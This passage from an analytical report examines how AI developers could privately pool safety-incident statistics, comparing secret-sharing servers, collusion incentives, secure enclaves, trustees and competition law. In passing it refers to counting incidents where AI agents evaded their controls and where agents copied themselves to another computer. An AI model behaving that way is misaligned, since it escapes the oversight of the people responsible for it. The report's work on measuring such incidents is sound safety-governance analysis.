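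If the two aggregators had colluded anyway, they would have seen reports without names. Each phone also changed some of its answers at random before splitting them, but with the published setting it changed only about 1 answer in 3,000, so most of the remaining protection came from removing the phones' identities. An AI pool could not remove its members' identities, because the servers need signed reports from all six members to prevent other attacks. Even without names, the developers could probably guess which member had sent each of most of the six numbers.

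Apple also uses two servers for its own statistics, for example to learn which kinds of photo people take at popular places. In Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, the leader and the helper each add noise, but the design doesn't specify who runs them. Talwar and colleagues write that different parts of one organisation could do so, which would avoid a single point of vulnerability and make a breach easier to detect, but that separate organisations would be significantly better. Two departments of one company can guard against a rogue employee, but not against an order from the company's chief executive or from a court. An AI pool run this way would amount to a trusted central party with good internal controls.

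These systems are an encouraging precedent for the technology, but they give less assurance that the operators will be honest. An operator has little reason to care how quickly a page loaded on one person's computer, whereas at least five companies would like to know F's incident count.

### Whether rivalry would keep two developers apart

Two of the six developers could run the servers, and competitors may look like the safest choice. *MORSE* (2024) argues that two rival cloud companies have no interest in colluding, because a company that showed its shares to the other would give its rival evidence of a data leak. The rival could then use privacy law to have the company penalised and take its customers.

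This works if one company reveals its shares and the other doesn't. Suppose instead that A runs server 1, F runs server 2, and they swap their shares of the other four developers' reports at the same moment:

| Developer | Share A holds | Share F holds | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 | 88 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 18 | 7 |
| D | 22 | 80 | 1 |
| E | 64 | 39 | 2 |

A and F now know that the other four had 10 incidents between them. Each can subtract those 10 and its own count from the published total of 23, so A learns that F had 9, and F learns that A had 4. Each has learned five figures and revealed only its own count, to one rival. Nobody else learns anything new, and neither company can report the other without admitting its own part.

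Rivalry is a better deterrent before the swap, because one company has to suggest it and the other could refuse and tell everyone. Suppose that exposure would harm F twenty times as much as the other companies' figures would benefit it. F should then expect to lose by suggesting a swap if it thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance (1 in 21) that A would report it. Exposure would end the pool, invite lawsuits and embarrass a company that presents itself as careful about safety, so a factor of twenty isn't absurd. This may well be enough to deter two companies that truly dislike each other.

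But AI developers have closer ties than rivals usually do. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three investors also sell cloud computing. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The same three companies are planning the joint standards body. There are good reasons for this cooperation, but it also means that their staff meet regularly and could find out informally whether the others would collude. However, a company caught misusing its server would risk all its other joint work.

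Two rivals would find it awkward to keep a close watch on each other, though supporters of the idea might expect them to. If A sent an inspector to examine server 2 while it was working, the inspector might see the shares that A lacks. A and F could safely inspect each other's machines only when the machines held no data.

B, C, D and E would bear most of the loss if the arrangement failed, and they could not check it. They could reasonably refuse to join, especially since outsiders could run the servers at little cost.

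### What a lawsuit could reach

Both operators may have to obey the same court, even if they would never cooperate voluntarily. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Counts of how often agents evaded their controls could be relevant to such a case.

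In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery, and can subpoena them from outsiders. No pool exists, so nobody has tested how a judge would treat secret shares. But suppose OpenAI and Google ran the two servers. Both are defendants, so the plaintiffs could request the shares from each and add them together. The plaintiffs would then have the counts of every member, including Amazon and Microsoft, which they haven't sued.

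If two American non-profits ran the servers, plaintiffs seeking the figures would need two subpoenas. Each operator could object that the material was confidential or that its shares were meaningless numbers. Either set of shares would be meaningless alone, but a judge who understood the system would see why the plaintiffs wanted both. The judge might allow only lawyers and expert witnesses to see the figures. Even so, the shares would have been combined without either operator breaking a promise.

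This adds little risk for the companies in the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs could already ask each defendant for its incident log, which contains far more than a count. Using two servers protects a developer from the seizure of a central database, but not from a demand for its own records. The extra risk falls mainly on members outside the lawsuit and on any defendant whose log no longer matches what it submitted.

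Deleting shares promptly is the best defence, because an operator can't hand over what it no longer has. This works less well when developers run the servers, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep evidence that may be relevant, and so might have to stop deleting shares. An organisation outside the case can usually keep deleting them as normal until it receives a subpoena or court order. It could then warn the developers before they sent the next quarter's reports, unless the order required secrecy.

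Government orders are more likely to include such a requirement. Mozilla and ISRG are both based in California, so the same state courts and federal government have power over both operators of the Firefox system.

### Five pairs compared

The same questions can be asked of any pair of operators:

| Pair | Who would gain from collusion | Who could compel both | What they might share | What exposure would cost |
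|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival developers | Both | A court hearing a case against both, or their government | Investors, cloud suppliers, industry bodies | The pool, some reputation and perhaps damages, but probably not their main business |
| A developer and a non-profit | The developer | Their government and courts, if both are in one country | Donations, directors, former staff | Much less for the developer than for the non-profit |
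| An industry body and a regulator | The regulator, and the body's most influential members | Their government and courts, and possibly the regulator itself | Regular meetings and incident data | Members' trust in the body, and companies' willingness to talk to the regulator |
| Two non-profits in one country | Neither commercially, though the figures might help their research or campaigns | That country's government and courts | Donors, software, staff | Possibly the survival of both |
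| Operators in two countries | Depends on who they are | Usually no single court, but two governments could cooperate | Software, suppliers, a parent company | Depends on who they are |

If one developer, A, and a non-profit ran the two servers, they would be following the Firefox model. That model suits Mozilla because no other company wants the statistics. In an AI pool, the other five developers would ask why A should hold one of the two shares of everyone's data. A could also recover that data by colluding with just the non-profit, which might depend on donations from technology companies. This arrangement is safer than having two developers run the servers, since the non-profit gains nothing from the figures, but a second outsider could provide the same benefits as A.

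If an industry body and a regulator ran the two servers, their mutual suspicion might help prevent collusion, but the regulator may have legal power over the industry body. A regulator that holds one set of shares and can demand documents from the industry body could lawfully obtain the second set without the body's consent. An agency that only writes standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no such powers, but it belongs to the same government as agencies that do. The Associated Press's account of testing officials reporting informally to a White House office suggests that the boundary between these agencies isn't firm.

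Stan reports that the planned standards authority would have no government oversight, so nobody outside the industry would be responsible for checking how it handled its shares.

The Covid system also gave one of the two sets to a government agency. But the United States government had no obvious use for one phone's alerts, whereas it might have several uses for one developer's incident count.

Two non-profits would have the least to gain from colluding and the most to lose, but not every non-profit would be suitable. METR has the technical skill, but it already receives confidential information from several developers and studies the incidents that the pool would count, so it has more reason than most to be curious about each developer's figures. Two organisations with the same main donor would also be a poor choice, since the donor could put pressure on both.

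ISRG is the obvious candidate to run one server because it already provides this service, but it would need to address its ties to the industry. One of its directors, David Nalley, works for Amazon, which would contribute to the pool. Its sponsors range from small businesses to Fortune 100 companies, and its founding sponsors included Cisco, which helped to draft the SAFE incident exchange. A director doesn't normally have access to servers, and ISRG could exclude Nalley from decisions about the pool. It could also publish how much funding it receives from each member.

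The second operator should be in another country, so that no single court could easily order both to hand over their shares. A university or a national statistical office might be able to run the server. Statistical offices already keep companies' figures confidential, and the law often stops them from passing them to other parts of government. The operator should have no American parent company and should not rent its server from an American cloud company, because US courts can order American companies to produce data they control abroad. Two friendly governments could still help each other collect evidence, but each request would take time and a second court might refuse it.

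Weaker ties between the operators improve privacy but make a correct total harder to guarantee. In principle, even a Chinese state laboratory could hold one set of shares, since it could learn nothing from them alone and an American non-profit holding the other set would be very unlikely to hand it over. But either operator can alter the total, and DAP can't stop a server from refusing to release its sum. The developers need two organisations that would never exchange secrets but will reliably complete a calculation together every quarter. A pair from two countries on reasonably good terms would probably be the best compromise.

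If one developer paid most of both operators' costs, it could pressure both and undermine that independence. The six members could instead pay equal amounts, several years in advance, into a fund that none of them controls. With operators of this kind, separate software and deletion on the day of each calculation, the claim of non-collusion would be about as credible as a two-server design allows, but the developers would still have to trust that the operators were not colluding.

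## Ways to weaken or remove the two-server assumption

The developers could avoid relying on two outside operators by each running a server themselves. Six AI companies can keep their servers online all year to add up each other's figures. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio for a handful of servers and millions of devices because a phone cannot do this.

### One server per developer

Prio3 works with any number of servers, and Barnes and colleagues require only one of them to be honest for the figures to stay private. With six servers, F would split its 9 incidents into six shares, for example 35, 12, 77, 60, 4 and 23. These add up to 211, which is 9 modulo 101. F would send one of the first five shares to each of the other developers' servers and keep the 23. The servers would then add the shares as they do with two servers.

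If A, B, C, D and E add their shares of F's count, they get 188, or 87 modulo 101. Without the remaining share, the 23 on F's own server, they can't tell whether F had no incidents or fifty. Each member therefore has to trust only its own server. Two rival operators can no longer read everyone's figures by swapping shares, because A and F together would hold only two of the six shares of anyone else's count.

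This arrangement also limits what plaintiffs could obtain through a lawsuit. The non-profits' suit of November 2026 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Amazon or Microsoft. If those six companies formed the pool, the shares that the four defendants held would not reveal Amazon's count, because Amazon would hold one of the six shares itself.

The developers should still avoid all running the same program, because one flaw in it could open all six servers.

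The main drawback is that any member can block the total by withholding its sum, and the last to publish has the best opportunity. If F waits until the other five sums are public, it can add its own, see that the total is 23, and then report a technical fault. The members could avoid this by sending their encrypted sums to an outside collector that opens them only when all six have arrived, so that a member that withheld its sum would not learn the total either.

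Any member can also falsify the total by changing its own sum. The secret multiplier that would expose a dishonest outside server doesn't help here, because everyone who knows the multiplier also runs a server. Public commitments still work, because if each developer commits to all six of its shares, the collector can check every server's sum against the commitments and identify any that are false.

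The developers would also need to replace Prio's validity proofs, which are reliable only if every server is honest, because F's own server would now help check F's report. F knows all six shares of that report, so it can work out what the other five servers will contribute to the check and choose its own contribution to make the result zero. It could then submit a number over the limit, such as 5,000, and pass. Each developer would instead need to give a conventional zero-knowledge proof that the number behind its commitments is within the limit, which the others can check without relying on any server. These proofs are slower, but that matters little for six reports a quarter.

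A larger group of servers would need some new software. DAP, as drafted, supports only a leader and one helper. Barnes and colleagues describe a "star" pattern for larger groups, in which one server gathers the others' messages and sends back the result, but the members would need their own rules for uploads, deadlines and collection. They would also have to give up the search for shared attack strings, since Poplar1 works with exactly two servers. They could still use Prio3 for a checklist of known behaviours.

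A developer that didn't want to run a server could nominate somebody to run one for it. That would still be easier than finding two operators acceptable to all six developers, because each nominee would need the trust of only one company.

### How many failures six servers could survive

If computing the total requires every server, a single server failure prevents it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh explain in an appendix to the Prio paper why tolerating such failures weakens privacy. Suppose there are *s* servers and the pool must produce a correct total even if *k* of them fail. The remaining *s* − *k* servers must then be able to do the whole calculation alone. If those servers are dishonest, they can run it on a single developer's report and read the count. The pool can therefore protect the figures against at most *s* − *k* − 1 dishonest servers.

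| Failed servers the pool can survive | Servers needed for a total | Most dishonest servers it can protect against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Developers would use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a line or curve, so that recovering the number doesn't require every share. Suppose there are three servers and any two should be enough. F draws a random number, say 40, and uses the line 9 + 40*t* modulo 101, whose value at *t* = 0 is its count. Server 1 receives the value at *t* = 1, which is 49. Server 2 receives 89 and server 3 receives 28. Two points determine a line, so servers 1 and 2 can recover 2 × 49 − 89 = 9, while one point alone fits every possible count. The servers can still add their shares, because the sum of several lines is another line. If any five of six servers should be enough, F would use a curve that takes five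 points to determine.

Requiring five servers instead of six barely weakens the developers' protection. It would let five colluding members learn the sixth member's count, but they can already do that by subtracting their own counts from the published total. The lost protection matters only if the pool publishes a band or a threshold instead of an exact total, because the five would then learn an exact count rather than a range.

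Lowering the requirement from five servers to four would weaken privacy more. A, B, C and D could then read E's 2 and F's 9 separately, whereas from the total they could learn only that the two numbers add up to 11. Requiring five servers therefore looks like the best choice for a pool of six. Once F had submitted its report, it could no longer block the total by switching off its server, although it could still refuse to submit.

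A server that reports a false sum is harder to deal with than one that fails. If any five sums determine the total and one of the six is false, the members will see that the six don't fit one curve, but they can't tell which sum is wrong because any five will fit some curve. The commitments let the members identify the false sum and ignore it. Without commitments, the pool could correct one false sum only by lowering the number of servers required to four, which would protect against only three colluding servers.

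A two-server pool can't survive the failure of either server, because a server that could produce the total alone could also read every report alone. Adding a third outside operator and requiring any two of the three to produce the total would keep the pool running if one failed, but three pairs of operators could then collude instead of one.

### Making collusion unprofitable

Developers that preferred outside operators could try to give those operators a financial reason not to collude. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a game. A host splits a secret bit, 0 or 1, into two shares and gives one to each of two players. The first to name the bit correctly wins $2 and the other loses $4, while a wrong guess costs $4. If the players combine their shares, both know the answer and race to announce it. Each has an even chance of winning and so loses $1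 on average, which means neither should want to combine shares.

Their full scheme is for private database look-ups, but they write that it also applies to additive secret sharing. Each operator pays a deposit and earns a fee for honest service. The first colluder to report the collusion keeps its deposit, and the other loses a penalty. If the operators will work together only once, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance, collusion doesn't pay as long as

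fee + ½ × penalty > value of the secret to each operator.

If the quarter's figures are worth $1 million to each operator and the fee is $50,000, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 million. A large company could easily risk that much, but a small non-profit might not.

The result is much less favourable when nobody knows how long the arrangement will last. The operators can then collude quietly every quarter, because each would lose its future gains by reporting the other. To overcome this, the reward for reporting has to exceed

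δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − *q*) × value of the secret,

where δ is how much an operator values next quarter's money compared with this quarter's, and *q* depends on how many operators there are to choose from. If two servers handle each round and the developers pick them at random from ℓ operators, *q* = (ℓ − 2)/(ℓ − 1). With only two operators, *q* is zero. If δ is 0.98, the reward must exceed $49 million. The quarterly fee must be higher still, so that no developer profits by helping one operator to frame the other. With 50 operators to choose from, a reward of a little over $1 million would do.

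Gong and colleagues had blockchains in mind, where thousands of computers can answer a query. An AI safety pool would struggle to find two suitable operators, let alone 50. It could hire two for exactly twelve quarters and rule out renewal. That would formally satisfy the easier condition, but the operators might still hope to keep working together.

An incident count also makes poor evidence, because an operator could guess it. One who followed the news might correctly name F's count without seeing any shares, and then accuse an innocent partner. The scheme uses random decoys and fines for false accusations to make guessing unprofitable. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej take another approach, called secret sharing with snitching, in which an illegal reconstruction leaves a colluder with proof that it happened. Gong, Kate and colleagues write in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret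 Sharing* that this proof is available only if the colluders use a particular kind of joint computation, and that they may choose another method.

Gong, Kate and colleagues call operators that money doesn't influence malicious, and prove that their basic mechanism works with up to *k* − 2 of them when recovering a secret takes *k* shares, which allows none with two servers. If an intelligence agency controlled server 1 and didn't care about its deposit, server 2 could safely collude with it, report first and collect the reward. With six servers and all six shares required, the mechanism could tolerate up to four malicious operators.

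This mechanism works less well if any five of the six shares are enough. Five colluding servers could then blame the sixth, because the evidence shows only that some five took part. The same paper has a second mechanism that protects the innocent, but it requires that a few confessions identify the whole group. With five out of six, even four confessions leave two servers that could be the fifth culprit.

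The colluders can also write their own contracts. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study operators who each put money into a side agreement that destroys it if anyone reports them. Anonymous reporting doesn't help, because the agreement can destroy everyone's money without anyone identifying the informant. The researchers prove that *n* colluders who have each paid an official deposit *D* can defeat any reporting scheme with side deposits of (*n* − 1) × *D* each.

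They also give a scheme that resists smaller side deposits. If exactly one operator reports, it receives all the official deposits, and if two or more report, nobody gets anything back. When the secret is worth *V* to each operator and the deposit is slightly above *V* + γ, the scheme holds as long as no side deposit exceeds (*n* − 1) × γ. Take a secret worth $1 million and official deposits of about $2 million:

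| Servers that must collude | Scheme holds against side deposits up to | Side deposits that always defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 1,000 | $999 million | $1,998 million |

The defence is strong for large groups and weak for two servers, where the colluders need only match the official deposits. The model also assumes that all operators want money and that somebody can estimate *V* in advance. For a custodian of digital currency, *V* is roughly the amount in the account, but nobody knows what a rival would pay for F's incident count.

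Two non-profits operating the servers would probably not sign a contract to destroy each other's savings, and such a contract would itself be evidence against them. But they might trust each other enough to collude without one. Gong (2025) explains in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* that when colluders would never harm one another, incentives can at best keep the group small, and only if the secret loses value as more people learn it. That does not help here, because two operators are enough to recover every figure.

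None of these incentives prevents a court from ordering both operators to hand over their shares, or an intruder from stealing them. A large contractual penalty and immunity for the first operator to confess would cost little and might deter a manager tempted to collude. The developers should include both clauses, but choose the operators as carefully as they would without them.

### Shares that identify the leaker

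A developer could more easily sue a dishonest operator if a leaked share identified who leaked it. Ordinary shares can't prove who leaked them, because the developer created them and could have leaked them itself. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan have the developer and each server create the share together. Only the server knows one part of the share, so the developer can't falsely accuse an honest server. Another part contains a secret that only the developer knows and can use to trace a leak.

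Suppose a buyer offers each server $100 for its share and supplies a program that disguises the share before sale. One tracing method can still identify at least one seller and produce evidence for a judge. It requires a threshold of at least four shares, so it would suit six servers but not two. The developer must also obtain what the servers sold, for example by employing the buyer as a decoy. If enough servers combine their shares in private, there is no sale for the method to trace.

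Later work focuses on operators who offer a program that hides their shares and reveals the secret once a buyer adds the missing ones. Hoffmann, in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, credits this model to Boneh, Partap and Rotem, who also gave the first practical constructions. The model might apply if one of two operators looked for a buyer before its partner had agreed to anything. But Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, show that an operator can easily build such a program to defeat all the earlier tracing methods. They give stronger methods, one of which needs only standard cryptographic assumptions.

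Tracing may also conflict with the public commitments used to check the servers' sums. A tracer feeds invented shares into the seller's program and studies its answers. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *TSS-PV* that if genuine shares are publicly checkable, the program can detect the invented ones and return no answer. The pool would have to choose between tracing and commitments, or adopt a much newer design intended to provide both. It should probably keep the commitments, because correct totals matter more to it than a method that catches only operators who sell to strangers.

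### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see inside it. In a process called attestation, the chip can sign a fingerprint of the program running inside, so outsiders can check that it is the program they approved. Six developers could send their counts to one enclave, encrypted so that only the approved program can read them. The program would publish the total and erase the individual counts.

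No secret sharing is necessary, and the program can do much more than add. It could apply the p% rule before releasing a total, find an exact median, or flag F's zero as unlikely and send F a private request to check it. It could also publish only a band, so that nobody sees the exact total. The developers would have to agree on all of these steps in advance, because nobody could look at the figures afterwards and decide to try something else.

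Anthropic has already taken part in a small trial of the technique. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test a model without Anthropic seeing the institute's questions or the institute seeing the model. The participants used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset as stand-ins for the model and the questions. They ran the test in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 chip.

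The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and they spent the rest agreeing on what to run. A researcher wrote the code using fabricated versions of the model and the questions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code before the real run.

Adding six numbers is far simpler than the pilot's task and wouldn't need an H100, so the pilot is good evidence that developers could manage the technical side. It is weaker evidence that they would trust an enclave with real secrets, since nothing in the trial was secret. Participants also complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser, and a company's lawyers would probably feel the same way.

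With an enclave, the developers have to trust the chip maker instead of the server operators. Attestation relies on a key built into the hardware. If the maker certified a fake enclave, someone stole its keys, or a government forced it to cooperate, the developers could send their counts to a machine that only appeared to be protected. They also have to trust whoever checks the signatures. Microsoft and Nvidia did this in the pilot, but Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run that service. The pool should choose someone else, since Microsoft would be a contributor and Nvidia signed the White House accord.

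Hardware can also leak by accident. A side-channel attack infers secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that researchers regularly find such weaknesses and that they expect more. Both work at Google, which uses enclaves for its own statistics, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Google puts cryptography inside the enclave so that a hardware failure does not expose individual figures. In the system Gascón and Raykova describe, each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages together without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold information that can be used to decrypt the sum, with noise added for differential privacy, but not the individual messages. Attestation lets everyone check that the server is running the published code. The system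 will measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

A pool could get similar double protection by running each of its two Prio3 servers in an enclave. Someone who wanted F's count would then have to defeat the hardware protection as well as obtain both shares. An operator also could not alter its software to change the total without being detected, because the altered software would have a different fingerprint. The two enclaves should use chips from different makers, because one newly discovered flaw could otherwise compromise both. This is probably the best improvement for a pool that wants outside operators, although each operator would have to install security updates promptly and the developers would have to approve each new version.

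### The case for an ordinary trustee

All these designs protect the figures by preventing anyone from reading them. A trusted central party can read them, which is a great advantage for safety statistics. It can question an odd figure, such as D's 13 or F's zero, and if a developer finds an old incident, it can correct last year's total without asking anyone to resubmit.

A trustee can also read descriptions of the incidents, so it could notice that incidents filed under different headings had the same cause, or that two companies were describing the same attack. It could then publish a lesson with the identifying details removed, which would help engineers more than any total. METR's work with four developers shows that companies will sometimes trust an outsider in this way.

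The choice of trustee involves some compromises:

- An accountancy firm already keeps secrets for competing clients and has no stake in AI policy, but it would need to hire people who understand agents.
- An industry body has that knowledge and its members' confidence, though its largest members may have too much influence over it.
- A regulator can demand logs and punish false figures. Developers would fear that it might use an honest count against them.

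A contract could deal with many of the dangers. It could restrict access to a few named people, bar them from working for any member for several years, and require the trustee to delete each company's count once the total is final. It could also require the trustee to contest subpoenas and warn the members about them, where the law allows. The trustee could work outside the United States and carry insurance against a leak. Six incident counts are much less sensitive than the unpublished accounts that auditors of listed companies handle every quarter.

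Secret sharing would still be safer than a trustee against leaks and seizure. But much of that advantage disappears if one firm audits all six developers' inputs, since that firm reads every count, as a trustee would.

If all six developers would accept the same trustee, they should probably use one, at least until they have settled their definitions. The cryptography is worth using when a developer would otherwise refuse to take part, or when the developers fear that a government will take over whatever body holds the figures. They could also have a trustee read selected incident reports and advise on definitions, while the counts go through servers that the trustee doesn't control.

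| Option | Who must be trusted to keep counts private | What can go wrong | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside servers | At least one of the two operators | The operators collude, or a court or intruder gets both sets of shares; either server can stop or change the total | Sums, histograms and, with Poplar1, searches for shared strings |
| Six developers' servers, all required | Each developer trusts its own server | Any member can stop the total; standard validity proofs no longer work | Sums and histograms |
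| Six developers' servers, any five required | Each developer trusts its own server and at least one other | Five members can read the sixth's count, which an exact total would reveal anyway | Sums and histograms |
| Two outside servers with deposits and rewards | Operators who care about money and don't trust each other | Side contracts, friendship, outside pressure or false accusations defeat the incentives | The same as two outside servers |
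| Traceable shares | Enough servers that won't combine shares privately | The developer never obtains the leaked material, or the seller's program evades tracing | Depends on the design; Prio3 doesn't include tracing |
| One secure enclave | The chip maker, the attestation service and the program's reviewers | One hardware flaw or stolen key exposes every count | Any calculation agreed in advance |
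| Two outside servers in enclaves | At least one operator, or the hardware if both are dishonest | Both operators collude and also defeat the hardware; updates cause delays | Sums and histograms |
| Ordinary trustee | One organisation and its staff | A leak, misuse, seizure or a member's influence | Anything, including corrections and lessons from incident reports |

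## What competition law allows rivals to pool

Six competitors would receive a figure built from one another's business records, whether a trustee, two servers or an enclave did the adding. Competition authorities can treat that as an exchange of information between rivals, which is sometimes illegal even when its purpose is safety. Company lawyers will therefore have a say in any pool, and so far they have been cautious. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). They had not discussed how to counter it.

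### How an exchange of figures can be illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat price fixing and market division as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements, usually including exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

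Sharing figures can harm competition because rivals can learn from regular statistics whether any of them is discounting or expanding, which they need to know to keep prices high without a formal agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had given one another their latest prices on request, although they had never agreed on what to charge.

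A good purpose, such as safety, is a weak defence for an agreement that reduces competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because it implied that competition itself was undesirable. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that agencies shouldn't weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all. A pool of safety statistics would be easier to defend if its figures did not weaken competition, which depends on what it publishes.

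### Which safety figures are commercially sensitive

A rival can learn little about prices or output from incident counts. Agent-hours are more sensitive because they measure how much work a company's models are doing. Suppose the pooled hours rise from 40 million to 60 million in the next quarter, while F's rise from 13 million to 15 million. F learns that its share has fallen from 32.5 to 25 per cent and that the other five grew by two-thirds. It might respond by cutting its prices, which would be good for customers. But if the six had been quietly avoiding a price war, F could also infer that one of the others had probably started cutting prices.

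The pool could keep both totals secret and publish only the rate. It would have to round the rate, because 0.575 is exactly 23/40, and anyone who assumed whole millions of hours could guess both totals. Rounded to 0.58, the rate fits nine whole-million totals between 30 million and 50 million hours. But governments and insurers couldn't tell how many incidents the rate was based on or how much of a change in it was due to chance.

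A breakdown by type of work could reveal release dates. If developers run many more hacking evaluations before a launch, a jump in the pooled total suggests that one of them is about to release a model. A yes-or-no question can also reveal an unreleased capability. If only one company's agents have copied themselves to another computer, its rivals learn from the answer that somebody has a model able to do it. The pool could limit its questions to models already on the market, but developers would then learn about dangerous behaviour later.

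### The old American safety zone

For thirty years American companies had a numerical test to work with. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued it in 1993 for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and companies in other industries relied on it too, as the American Action Forum notes. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met all of its conditions. The pool in the example would have met most of them:

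| Condition | Pool of six developers |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Probably met with two outside operators; doubtful if developers run the servers |
| The data are more than three months old | Met if the pool delays publication |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Met, with six |
| No company supplies more than 25 per cent of a statistic | Not met: F supplies 39 per cent of incidents and 32.5 per cent of agent-hours |
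| Recipients can't identify any company's figure | Met for the two totals, unless members combine what they know |

C also breaks the 25 per cent limit because it has 30 per cent of the incidents, and its share of agent-hours is exactly at the limit. The agencies would examine the actual effects of a survey that missed a condition instead of accepting it automatically, but missing a condition did not in itself make the survey illegal.

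New members might not solve the problem. They would have to contribute 12 million agent-hours to bring F's share of the hours down to 25 per cent. At the pooled rate, those hours would add about 7 incidents, and F would still supply 30 per cent of the total. A count of developers that have seen a behaviour fits the old test better, because each of the six answers counts for about 17 per cent.

The 25 per cent limit is stricter than the p% rule that statistical offices use, which the full pool passes easily. Both are hard to apply when nobody can see the individual figures. F could calculate its own share from the total, but only after the exchange had happened.

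If each developer ran its own server, the arrangement might fail the old test's third-party condition because no outsider would manage the survey. Yet it would protect the figures better than having two outside operators run the servers.

### What American agencies have said since

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that companies can use modern software to draw conclusions from older and more aggregated data than the original rules assumed. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In January 2025 they replaced part of this material with guidelines on labour markets, in which they warn that exchanging pay information through an intermediary can still be illegal.

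In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on general guidelines to replace the old ones, and the FTC listed "information and data sharing" among the possible subjects. The Justice Department later extended the deadline for comments to 21 May (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, called replacing the old guidelines "key to promoting certainty". In August, Just Security noted that the agencies had still issued nothing on AI security collaboration, and in mid-November several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance.

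The think tank ITIF defends the former safe harbour in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), describing information sharing between competitors as overwhelmingly good for competition. But state attorneys general want case-by-case review instead of fixed numerical limits, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. They can bring antitrust cases themselves, so a new federal safe harbour might not satisfy a cautious company lawyer.

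### The European test

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, contain no equivalent of the 25 per cent limit. The Commission considers aggregated figures unlikely to restrict competition when it is difficult to work out any one company's figure. F's 39 per cent share would therefore matter only if it helped others estimate F's count. Even C, the rival best placed to try, could make only a rough estimate.

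The Commission makes an exception for very tight and stable oligopolies, where even an average can reveal that one company has stopped coordinating with the others. Six frontier developers are few enough that this exception might apply. But they often release models and overtake one another, so the market is hardly stable. An incident total would also be a poor way to detect a price cut, though a total of agent-hours would be a better way.

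Data do not become historical at a fixed age either. The Commission looks at how quickly the market moves and how often companies renegotiate prices, and in past cases it has treated company-level figures more than a year old as historical. Age matters less for totals that hide the individual companies. An annual total published some months after the year ends would be easier to defend than a quarterly one published as soon as the quarter ends.

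Competition law treats exchanges of information about the future much more harshly. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a monthly exchange between Portuguese banks, which included the margins they intended to charge on loans, could be illegal by its nature, without proof that it had raised prices. A safety pool's questions should therefore exclude planned releases and expected usage.

### Whether hiding the raw figures changes the analysis

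The European guidelines contain the best argument that secure aggregation helps a data pool comply with competition law. They say that members should in principle see only their own data and the final aggregated result, and they recommend technical measures and an independent manager to ensure this. Secure aggregation goes further, because the manager cannot read members' figures either. An ordinary survey company could hint to one client what another had submitted, or sell a more detailed report, but neither server could do so alone.

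The counter-argument is that competition law concerns what rivals learn and how they use it. F would receive the same totals, 23 incidents and 40 million agent-hours, whether two servers or an accountant added up the figures. If the totals help six companies avoid competing, sharing them is still harmful even when each company's figures stay hidden.

Recent American cases support the counter-argument. Agri Stats collected figures from meat processors and sold reports back to them. The Justice Department alleged that this helped processors raise prices and reduce output, and the two sides have since settled, according to the American Action Forum. In early 2026 the department also filed statements in two private cases about a benchmarking service (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Using an intermediary doesn't protect companies by itself. However, Agri Stats' reports were far more detailed than a single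 industry total, and they covered production and costs.

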